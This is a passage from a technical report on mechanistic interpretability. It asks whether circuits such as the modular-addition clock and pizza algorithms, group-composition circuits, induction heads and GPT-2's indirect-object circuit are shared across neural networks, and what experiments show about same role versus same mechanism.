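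Two students can share starting weights in two ways. They may start from the same trained model, or their base models may have started from the same random weights before any training. Only sharing a trained model gave a large advantage in both families. In OLMo, sharing just the random weights was no better than sharing nothing. The common origin that matters most therefore seems to be a trained model, which already has working circuits for the students to inherit.

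Pairs from the same model did not have even that advantage consistently when students learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token instead of from numbers. Those lists included probabilities for animal names, which could pass on the preference more directly. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names, some of the effect remained between copies of the same model, but almost none passed from a 160-million-weight Pythia model to a 410-million-weight one. Subliminal learning may therefore indicate common origin, but much less dependably than unit order does.

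### Is a shared recipe a kind of inheritance?

By Lankester's definitions, the similarity between induction heads in separately trained models is homoplasy. This classification applies zoological terms to neural networks by analogy, and none of the experiments described above tests it.

One could reply that such models do inherit their design, training data and objective. Animals don't inherit finished organs either. A child's eyes grow anew from inherited genes. If that is enough to make eyes homologous, the same reasoning might seem to apply equally well to two networks trained by the same recipe.

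This reply is partly right. Engineers copy designs from one model to the next, so attention heads in two transformers have a common origin as attention heads. But nothing in the design specifies an induction head, and each model develops its own during training. An animal, by contrast, inherits genes that already built eyes in its ancestors. Induction heads in two models are more like the wings of birds and bats, which share an origin only as forelimbs. Two models with the same random starting weights are similar, because their common ancestor, the untrained network, had attention heads but no induction heads.

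Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, and Tang and colleagues show that a preference can pass between models in this way without any shared weights. Homoplasy isn't quite the right word for the resulting likeness, because Lankester's two peoples made similar axes without any contact, whereas here one model has learned from the other. The likeness isn't descent in the sense of copied parts either, and Zhu and colleagues count a model trained on another's outputs as independent if its starting weights were independent. Training on another model's outputs is a reason to expect similar behaviour, but a weaker reason to expect that the same steps produce it.

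A shared training recipe makes similar components more likely but does not guarantee them, since networks that differ only in random seed sometimes reach different solutions. Researchers also cannot predict from the recipe where the components will be. A researcher who knows the circuit in Llama-7B can look at the same heads in Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of that model, but would have to search again in a model trained from scratch.

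### Kist's classification of architectures

Kist (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Similarity*, also uses biological terms, but to compare whole architectures instead of components of trained models. In this scheme, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, image networks with the same general design but different depths, are homologues. Convolutional networks and vision transformers, which classify images by quite different means, are an example of homoplasy. Kist suggests drawing a family tree of architectures based on their measured similarity, which might help engineers find promising designs or ones that fail after small changes.

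One way to measure this is to list each network's layers in order and align the lists with an algorithm that biologists use to compare DNA sequences. The algorithm lowers the score for mismatched layers and gaps. Kist acknowledges that it copes badly with networks that have parallel branches or connections that skip layers. The article also proposes an overall score:

S = αS₁ + βS₂ + γS₃

Here S₁ measures similarity of structure, S₂ similarity of function, and S₃ the interaction between them, while α, β and γ are their weights. A middling score could have several meanings, as with Arbib and Bota's degree of homology. Two networks might have the same structure but different functions, or the same function but different structures.

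The article is an opinion piece with no new experiments, and both reviewers approved it with reservations. Kist calls the biological analogies "conceptual rather than literal", since networks do not inherit features as organisms do. The article also uses convolutional networks and vision transformers as examples of both analogy and homoplasy, so its categories overlap. More seriously, a family tree based on similarity would group similar designs together whether one came from the other or engineers arrived at them separately. Papers and code often record who borrowed from whom, and those records would be a better basis for a tree.

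Two Pythia models that differ only in random seed have identical architectures, so they would be perfect structural matches under this scheme, even though no trained component of one comes from the other. Their induction heads can still be called homoplastic, because Kist compares the models' designs rather than what developed in them during training.

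## Experiments on small networks trained for the same task

Two networks with different trained weights may work in the same way. Researchers can check this most easily in small networks trained on arithmetic, because they can run them on every possible input and compare their workings with an exact mathematical description of the task. The most common task is modular addition, which is how people add hours. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3, because 15 is 3 more than 12. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, used the equivalent of a 59-hour clock. Their networks took two numbers from 0 to 58, which allows only 3,481 input pairs, and scored each of the 59 possible answers.

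### Two ways to add on a circle

The numbers' vectors start out random, and nothing in the network's design specifies that 8 follows 7 or that 0 follows 58. After training, the vectors often form a circle, a pattern that *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. But only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers, and fewer than 12% of those with two to four layers, passed their strict test for circular vectors. In some of the networks that failed, the vectors formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of those networks for later.

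A number a on such a circle has the coordinates:

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

Here p is the number of hours, and k is a whole number that sets the spacing. If p is 12 and k is 1, consecutive numbers are 30° apart, as on a clock face. If k is 5, they are 150° apart. A network usually has several circles with different spacings.

One way to add two numbers is to add their angles. On the 12-hour clock, 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The total is 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, and 3 is at 90°. Zhong and colleagues call this the "clock" algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues had already found it in transformers. Because the network has coordinates and not angles, it needs the standard formulas:

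cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
sin(wa + wb) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

7 is at about (−0.87, −0.5) and 8 is at about (−0.5, −0.87). The formulas turn these into (0, 1), the position of 3. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

The other algorithm, "pizza", avoids multiplying the inputs together. It takes the average of the two points, which for 7 and 8 is (−0.68, −0.68). This midpoint is inside the circle at an angle of 225°, and doubling the angle gives 450° again, so the answer is 3. In general, the midpoint is:

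cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in the second pair of brackets gives a direction that depends only on the sum. The first factor depends on the difference between the inputs and sets how far the midpoint is from the centre. For example, 4 + 11 also equals 3, but 4 and 11 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is only 0.26 from the centre, compared with 0.97 for 7 and 8. It is also on the other side of the centre, at 45°, but doubling 45° still gives 90°. All the midpoints for one answer therefore lie on a line through the centre, and the network only has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, a midpoint belongs to.

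The method fails for numbers exactly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a 59-hour clock, but some pairs come close, and their signal is weak. The pizza score shows this directly:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The network can double the angle using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Units that replace negative numbers with zero can easily compute absolute values in pairs, with one unit handling positive values and the other negative ones. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running this part of the network on every input but did not explain how its units do it, so even the name "pizza" covered an unexplained step.

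### Telling clock from pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared two kinds of one-layer transformer. The first had normal attention, in which a head multiplies the information it copies by a weight that depends on the tokens. This lets the head multiply one input by another, as the clock algorithm requires. In the second, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value, so the heads could only add the inputs.

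They then calculated how a small change to each number's vector would affect the scores. If a network uses only the average of the two vectors, changing either one should have the same effect. The effects were 99% similar in an example network with fixed attention and 33% similar in one with normal attention. They also measured whether the score for the correct answer depended on the difference between the inputs. On their scale, 0 means the score depends only on the difference, and values near 1 mean the difference hardly affects it. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the other.

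An intervention led to the same conclusion. Keeping only one circle in the fixed-attention network's vectors reduced its accuracy to 33%, and the network got every sum wrong when the inputs differed by certain amounts. With three circles, it reached 91%, because each circle is weak on different pairs of inputs. In the network with normal attention, accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs even with one circle, and three circles were enough for 100%.

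To find out which design choices mattered, Zhong and colleagues blended the two kinds of attention:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

M is the normal table of attention weights, J is a table of ones, and α runs from 0 (fixed attention) to 1 (normal attention). Networks mostly used pizza at low α and clock at high α, with a fairly sharp change between them. Wider networks switched to clock at a higher α. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because extra width strengthens the other layers more than it strengthens attention. Some networks near the boundary may use clock on some circles and pizza on others.

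By this account, networks with the same role can have different mechanisms, and a modest change in design can determine which mechanism they learn. In Lankester's terms, the forces were the same, but slightly different materials produced a different result.

### The dispute over group composition

Modular addition is the simplest case of a broader task, which is combining two operations from a group. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation from the set. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group. Given two of these rearrangements, a network can learn to output the one that is equivalent to doing the first and then the second.

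Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on seven groups, with two architectures and four random seeds for each. They concluded that all the networks used the same general method:

1. Convert the operations a and b into matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(ab), the matrix for the combined operation.
3. Score each possible answer c by multiplying ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c, then adding up the numbers on the diagonal of the result. The total is highest when c is correct.

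For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case of this method.

Most groups have several irreducible representations, which are basic sets of matrices that would work in these steps, just as modular addition has circles with different spacings. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on rearrangements of five objects, changing only the seed. Most learned two representations, usually the same two, but some learned different ones or more than two. Chughtai and colleagues called this evidence for "weak universality", in which networks draw on a common family of components, and against "strong universality", in which they all have the same ones. The periodic table of features that Olah and colleagues imagined could therefore list the possible components, but researchers would still have to look inside each network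 to see which ones it had.

Networks' choice of representation is not entirely arbitrary. Two of the representations use matrices of the same size, yet networks learned one far more often than the other. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, suggest that this is because the smallest complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the common representation and 100 for the rarer one. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that under an idealised form of training each neuron almost surely settles on a single representation. For groups in which order does not matter, such as modular addition, they also showed that random starting weights spread the neurons evenly across the representations.

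However, a network may not multiply matrices even if each of its neurons uses one representation. Stander, Yu and colleagues (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2023) trained networks with the same design on rearrangements of five and six objects and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They proposed that the neurons instead check simple facts about the answer.

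Suppose a neuron checks whether two rearrangements, applied in turn, move an object from place 5 to place 1. They do only if the first moves the object from place 5 to the same place from which the second moves an object to place 1. The neuron can compare these two places by giving the five possible places the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 for one rearrangement and 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the other. The values add up to zero exactly when the places match. If the total is positive, the neuron is active and the network can rule out every answer that moves an object from 5 to 1. Another neuron with the signs reversed covers the negative totals. There are 25 possible moves from a starting place to a destination, and knowing which of them a rearrangement makes is enough to identify it. The set of rearrangements that share one of these facts, such as moving an object from 5 to 1, is an example of a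 coset, so Stander and colleagues called these circuits coset circuits.

Stander and colleagues found this pattern, for one coset or another, in more than 99% of the neurons in 228 networks. Reversing the signs of the values for one of the two inputs reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it unchanged, as expected if the two inputs' values cancel. When they made the neurons respond to negative totals as well as positive ones, the networks' error fell, which the matrix account does not predict. They argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fitted cosets equally well, because neurons that respond to cosets also tend to line up with particular representations.

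Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons but that neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. They proposed a more detailed circuit that has both properties, and tested it by a stricter standard. A complete explanation should allow a computer to prove that the network is accurate without trying every input. They attempted such proofs for 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects. Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed an accuracy of 0% every time. Proofs based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks and took about a third of the time needed to try every input. For roughly half of the networks they guaranteed nothing, and many of those networks turned out to differ from the proposed circuit.

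Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the proof may have used needlessly cautious assumptions. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network in which the coset account could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. This finding is more troubling for interpretability research because it means an explanation can pass a series of well-designed interventions and still be wrong.

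All three teams studied the same network design on the same task, so their different explanations do not show that the networks differed. Anatomists have similarly described the same fold of cortex as agranular, dysgranular and granular. If the three teams had studied different networks, readers might have concluded that those networks had different mechanisms.

### The case that clock and pizza are one algorithm

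Two 2025 papers by overlapping groups of researchers argued that something similar had happened with clock and pizza. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proposed that all these networks use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

The theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders after certain divisions. On a 12-hour clock, the sum of 7 and 8 is 3, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Circles can supply these remainders. A circle with k = 4 places numbers with the same remainder after division by 3 at the same point, and a circle with k = 3 does the same for division by 4. Each circle narrows the answer to a few numbers, and only one number fits both circles.

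This does not work exactly for 59, which is prime, because no two numbers land on the same point. But a circle can still narrow the answer to numbers that are close together on it, and different circles place different numbers close together. If k is 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the next number up scores 0.99. If k is 17, the next number scores −0.24. Adding the two circles' scores gives 2 for the correct answer and about 0.76 for the next number.

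McCracken and colleagues tested both of Zhong and colleagues' types of transformer, along with simpler networks without attention. All the networks had one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input followed a simple wave as the numbers went round a circle. In many of the networks, they could replace the neurons' real inputs with fitted waves without reducing accuracy, though they used more complicated waves for the later layers of transformers. The number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of hours, as their theory predicted.

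This is a claim about mechanism, not just role, because a network that had memorised all 3,481 answers would add correctly without using this algorithm. But the description is very broad. McCracken and colleagues define an "approximate coset" as a run of neighbouring numbers on a circle, and they acknowledge that any neuron with a wave-like response will satisfy their theorem about approximate cosets. Finding these cosets in every network therefore adds little once we know that the neurons follow waves. McCracken and colleagues also accept that networks may carry out the algorithm through "very different pizza or clock circuits", and compare this to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently.

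Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) claimed more specifically, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, that networks with normal attention also use something very close to the pizza algorithm. They examined the inputs to the neurons just after the attention layer in a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, the inputs for each circle formed the flat disc that results from adding two points on a circle. The textbook clock algorithm would have produced only the rim. The clock network's neurons were also most active when the two numbers were close together on the circle, which Zhong and colleagues had considered distinctive of the pizza algorithm. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern, with only a very small difference between the two kinds of attention.

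A third design, which received the two vectors side by side instead of added together, was clearly different. It kept the positions of both numbers, so its inputs formed a torus (a doughnut shape), which needs four dimensions instead of the disc's two. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same class of solution because the disc is a flattened torus. But flattening loses information. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) are separate points on the torus that merge into one on the disc.

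The table shows how far networks with normal and fixed attention match at different levels of detail.

| What the description covers | Do the two kinds of network match? |
|---|---|
| The answer to each sum | Yes |
| Several circles that jointly identify the answer | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| The shape formed by the neurons' inputs for each circle | Almost exactly, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
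| How much the final scores depend on the difference between the inputs | No, by Zhong and colleagues' measurements |
| Which circles the network uses | Not necessarily, even if only the seed differs |

The measurements in the third and fourth rows can both be right, because networks may start from the same shape and process it differently afterwards. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have a good case that the original contrast was too sharp and that no network they examined followed the textbook clock algorithm, but they have not shown that the networks are interchangeable. The broad description is enough to predict whether a network for a 61-hour clock will use several circles. Predicting which sums a network will get wrong after losing all but one of its circles requires the finer description, since Zhong and colleagues found that the two kinds of network failed in different ways. Whether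 clock and pizza have the same mechanism therefore depends on how much detail the mechanism includes.

### Many explanations for one network

All these comparisons assume that each network has one correct explanation at a given level of detail. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first input is true or only the second.

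One of the two usual ways to explain a network is to find a circuit that can do the task alone and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in the XOR network and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. On average, each of these had about 536 interpretations in which every neuron's activity matched a step in a valid calculation.

Researchers can also start with a proposed algorithm and look for neurons that correspond to its steps. They test the match by changing a step in the algorithm, making the equivalent change to the neurons, and checking that both give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried just two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches in the same network, including some for each algorithm.

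Many of the 85 circuits presumably overlap, so the network does not contain 85 separate mechanisms for computing XOR. Even so, if two researchers each study one network and stop at the first circuit that passes, they may report different mechanisms for networks that work in the same way. They could also find a match only because both looked for the same algorithm. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that reliably predicts a network's behaviour may be good enough for many purposes.

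### What toy tasks cannot show about language models

If small networks trained on arithmetic converge on one method, the reason may be that the mathematics favours a few good solutions, rather than that neural networks generally converge. Circles suit modular addition because its numbers wrap around, and most of what a language model learns has no comparably exact structure. Variation between small networks is more informative, because it shows that training can produce different mechanisms even under simple, controlled conditions. It does not show how common this is in language models.

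Language models also perform many tasks with the same components. When Méloux and colleagues trained their networks on several logical functions at once, the number of valid explanations per function fell as they added functions, up to about four. But when they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations based on circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Language models are much larger than these networks and perform many more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

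Researchers can test a language model on every possible input and try every possible circuit only for a narrow task and a small set of components. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) used this approach for both small networks and language models. Its 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, tracked whether a running count was odd or even. All were 100% accurate, but the smallest set of units that carried the necessary information had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

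The language models were GPT-2 small, an early model from OpenAI, and five others with the same architecture. They had to identify which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. All six were at least 98.9% accurate. In each of the five other models, exactly one of the possible pairs among the 144 attention heads was enough to carry the information. GPT-2 small needed three heads.

The five models were trained the same way except for their seeds, so their contrast with GPT-2 small may come from how GPT-2 small was trained and not from chance. Only one pair of heads passed in each model, which is encouraging given that Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations for much smaller networks. However, attention heads are much larger units than single neurons, and knowing which two heads carry the information does not explain what they do with it.

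## Named attention heads across language models

Researchers usually name an attention head after what it does, because its number is arbitrary. The name depends on a test they can run on any transformer, so they can look for the same kind of head in many models without knowing how each head works. However, heads with the same name may have little in common beyond their test scores.

### The test for induction heads

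The behavioural test of Olsson and colleagues has two parts: prefix matching (attending to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one) and copying (raising that token's score). To measure prefix matching, they showed the model the same 25 random tokens four times in a row and calculated the average share of its attention that a head gave to the right tokens. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used a similar score, with 50 random tokens shown twice:

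S = (1/50) Σ A(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

Here r′ᵢ is a token in the second copy, rᵢ₊₁ is the token that followed it in the first copy, and A is the share of attention that the head gives to rᵢ₊₁ when it processes r′ᵢ. The score would be 1 for a head that always gives all its attention to rᵢ₊₁, and about 0.014 for a head that spreads its attention evenly over the text so far.

Olsson and colleagues measured copying by calculating how much a head's output directly raises the score of each possible next token, and what share of the increase goes to the token the head attends to. They used random tokens so that a head would not count as copying just because it raised the scores of plausible next words.

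Many researchers, including Yin and Steinhardt, measure only a head's attention. This can be misleading. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that attend to the right token and then lower its score. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which looked for the training examples that promote induction heads, also got worse results from attention alone than from a measure that included the head's output.

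Olsson and colleagues surveyed 34 transformers, the largest of which had 40 layers and 13 billion weights. Every model with at least two layers developed induction heads abruptly, early in training. Two outside researchers, Adam Scherlis and Tom Lieberum, reported induction heads in other models in comments published with the paper. Heads that pass the test are therefore very common. But Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, so their survey doesn't show how much the heads vary with the random seed.

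### Different mechanisms behind the same score

The standard induction circuit depends on a previous-token head, an earlier head that records which token came just before the current one. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second mechanism, based on position. In this mechanism, the earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position. The induction head adds one to that position and attends to the token there. Both kinds of induction head would pass the test, but disabling the model's previous-token heads should disable only the first kind.

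Olsson and colleagues also built transformers in which induction needs no earlier head. These blend the key at each position with the key before it:

kⱼ′ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Training sets α, and σ(α) is always between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is close to 0, the key at "Dursley" comes almost entirely from "Mr", so a head can find "Dursley" by looking for "Mr". One-layer models with this change became much better at using earlier text, but ordinary one-layer models did not.

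Even the standard description of an induction head may be incomplete. In a two-layer model, Scherlis replaced the attention of a previous-token head with perfect attention to the previous token. This recovered 99% of the performance that the model lost without the head. Replacing the induction head's attention with a simple version of the standard pattern recovered only about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The rest presumably came from something else the induction head does.

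Some heads that pass the test also do more than repeat text. Olsson and colleagues described three in their 40-layer model:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

When the model reads a sentence in German after the same sentence in English, the translation head attends to the English equivalent of the German word that should come next. Researchers tested the pattern-matching head on lines such as "June grape: 1", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. The head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same combination of categories. Removing this model's induction heads to stop it repeating text might therefore also make it worse at translation.

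### Induction heads and in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues wanted to show that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to make better predictions. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced this difference. They did not repeat this experiment on their larger models, where the main evidence was that induction heads and in-context learning appeared at the same time.

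Other researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several worked examples of a task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads that seem to carry a compact representation of such a task. Yin and Steinhardt compared these function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models, with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. They scored each head as follows:

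1. Average the head's output over prompts that each contain ten examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show what the task is.
3. Insert the average output into the model as it reads a shuffled prompt, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by function vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap. In the others, 5% to 15% overlapped. But heads that scored highly on one measure also tended to score fairly highly on the other. So when Yin and Steinhardt removed one type, they left the top heads of the other type in place.

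In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads in this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function vector heads reduced it substantially. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smaller models, though the difference shrank as models got larger. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from using the same name for two different abilities.

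Yin and Steinhardt consider their results a challenge to strong versions of universality. Both types of head mattered about equally for few-shot learning in the smallest model, but not in larger ones. So even if a researcher correctly identifies induction heads in a small model and a large one, the heads may not be equally important in both.

The function vector paper also found heads in the language model GPT-J that attend like induction heads on few-shot prompts but not on repeated random tokens. Someone who looked only at few-shot prompts would have mislabeled them as induction heads.

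Heads can also change type during training. In seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then fell. No head changed from a function vector head to an induction head. Each head that changed shares an origin with an earlier induction head, because it is the same set of weights after more training, but its main role is different.

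Another possibility is that these heads still perform induction but divide their attention among several functions. Yin and Steinhardt doubt this because removing function vector heads with low induction scores still harms few-shot learning. This result shows that function vector heads can be useful without performing induction, but it doesn't show that the heads that once performed induction have stopped doing so.

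### Surveys of newer models

Researchers were still finding induction heads in 2026. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports an induction score of 0.94 for the strongest of the 208 heads in Google's Gemma-2-2B. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) studied three models that each use about a billion weights at a time: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Each model needed a group of just three or four heads to continue repeated random sequences. Removing random heads from the same layers did no harm in Pythia or OLMo. In OLMoE, removing the induction heads had only 1.4 times the effect of removing random heads, perhaps because those layers contained many similar heads.

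*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found much less dependence on the top heads. Removing the five heads with the highest induction scores eliminated 3.6% to 63.7% of the improvement on repeated text, depending on the model. The effect was smallest in GPT-2 large (3.6%) and GPT-2 medium (4.7%), where other heads apparently compensated. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes similar compensation in a Pythia model with 160 million weights, where some heads' induction scores rose as others fell.

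The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different models and chose the heads differently. But they show that a head can have a high score even if the model hardly depends on it. Testing whether the model depends on a head requires an intervention, and removing one head at a time may miss heads that can replace one another.

The location of induction heads also varies. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three Pythia models with three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the largest of each having about 7 billion weights. High induction scores were scattered across many layers in the larger Pythia models but concentrated in certain layers in Qwen2.5. The paper attributes this difference to Qwen2.5's grouped-query attention, an architecture in which several heads share keys and values, but the two families also had different training data. Gemma-2-2B also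 uses grouped-query attention and has induction heads in layers 4, 15, 17 and 22, so that design does not always concentrate them.

*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studied a model with a different design, which compresses the keys and values of all its heads together. All five of the model's induction heads were in layer 12. But the test for induction used short children's stories instead of random tokens, so some heads may have scored well by attending to likely words rather than by induction.

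Selecting heads by rank creates another problem, because every model has a top five or a top 2%, whether or not those heads do anything distinctive. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports "retrieval-transition heads" in models as large as Qwen2.5 32B and Phi-3.5 42B, and maps the 50 highest-scoring heads in each. Those 50 are evidence of such heads only if their scores are high compared with those of ordinary heads and removing them has the expected effect. Brain researchers who match connectivity fingerprints face the same problem, since one area will always be the closest match.

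Induction heads within one model can also have a common origin. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion weights that engineers grew from four layers by repeatedly copying layers and training further. Its twelve strongest induction heads trace back to four heads in the original model. Induction heads in models trained at full depth from the start have no such common ancestor.

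### Trott's five axes

Trott proposed five "axes" along which circuits in two models might correspond. The idea is borrowed from neuroscientists, who classify brain cells by features such as their connections and the genes they use. The table applies the axes to induction heads.

| Axis | What the two circuits share | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job | Heads that pass the behavioural test are common, but their importance varies |
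| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training | They usually appear after about 1 to 5 billion tokens |
| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth | Their depth varies considerably |
| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way | They often use a previous-token head, but not always |
| Configurational | Their weights form a similar pattern or lie in a similar region | Trott knew of no study that had tested this |

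Trott considers induction heads a promising case because they appear to correspond on the first four axes, but this overstates the match on two of them. Trott writes that they tend to occupy similar relative positions, but Olsson and colleagues found them in the last layer of small attention-only models and mostly in the first half of models with 24 and 40 layers. Trott also writes that induction heads share a relational structure by definition, because they belong to circuits with previous-token heads. This is true of the original circuit, but the behavioural test does not check for previous-token heads, and GPT-2's position-based circuit seems to use a different kind of earlier head.

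The functional axis corresponds to what this report calls "same role", and the relational and configurational axes provide evidence about mechanism. None of the five axes covers shared origin. Two heads can appear at the same point in training without descending from a common component.

### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on previous-token heads, which he calls 1-back heads. They are simpler than induction heads and often supply information to them. He used nine random seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and ran the models on sentences from ten English stories. For each head, he calculated:

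R = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ A(i, i − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention the head gives to the previous token when processing token i. The sum starts at the second token because the first has nothing before it. In a four-token sentence, a head that gave the previous token 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 of its attention would score 0.8.

Trott measured the highest-scoring head in each model at 16 points during training. In all four sizes, the score rose sharply between about step 512 and step 2,000, usually around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens of training. The curves for different seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for different sizes. In larger models, the score started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher level.

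This is good evidence that previous-token heads appear at a similar stage, but the correlations exaggerate how closely the models agree, because any curves that stay low and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. Pythia's developers also saved no copies of the models between steps 512 and 1,000, so differences within that period can't be detected. The models all learned from the same data, so the results don't show whether the timing would be similar with other data.

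Position was less consistent. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the strongest heads were usually in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Scores tended to peak in the middle layers across the four sizes, but the match was weak. A researcher could therefore use one Pythia model to predict roughly when another will develop a previous-token head, but would still have to search for the head.

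In his plain-language account of the work, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott stresses that the test was purely behavioural. He did not remove any heads, so he did not establish what the models used them for.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named heads using much more evidence. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to". The right answer is "Anna", the indirect object, and GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of their examples. Their explanation has three main steps:

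1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "Tom" has appeared twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "Tom") use this information to steer the next group of heads away from "Tom".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Anna", and copy it into the prediction.

They worked backwards from the answer with a method called path patching. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the answer with its contribution from a similar sentence that contained three unrelated names. Making this change to any one of three heads greatly weakened the model's preference for "Anna". On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to the right name.

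To test whether the three heads copy names, Wang and colleagues used the heads' weights to calculate what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Attention, interventions and weights therefore all support the label "name mover", whereas most surveys of induction heads rely on attention alone.

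The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. One class consists of induction heads, which here help the duplicate-token heads by signalling that "Tom" has appeared before, rather than predicting which token comes after "Tom". Wang and colleagues were surprised to find them in this role. The behavioural test would identify these heads correctly but would not show what they contribute to this task.

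Another class of heads, the backup name movers, usually does little but takes over when the main name movers are removed. Removing an important head may therefore have little effect, which makes removal experiments harder to interpret. The circuit also failed Wang and colleagues' hardest tests of completeness, and they did not study the feed-forward layers in detail.

### The circuit in Pythia

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the same circuit in Pythia models and followed it through 300 billion tokens of training. In models with between 160 million and 2.8 billion weights, they measured what share of the effect at each step of the circuit came from the expected types of head. For example, they compared the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers with that of all earlier heads.

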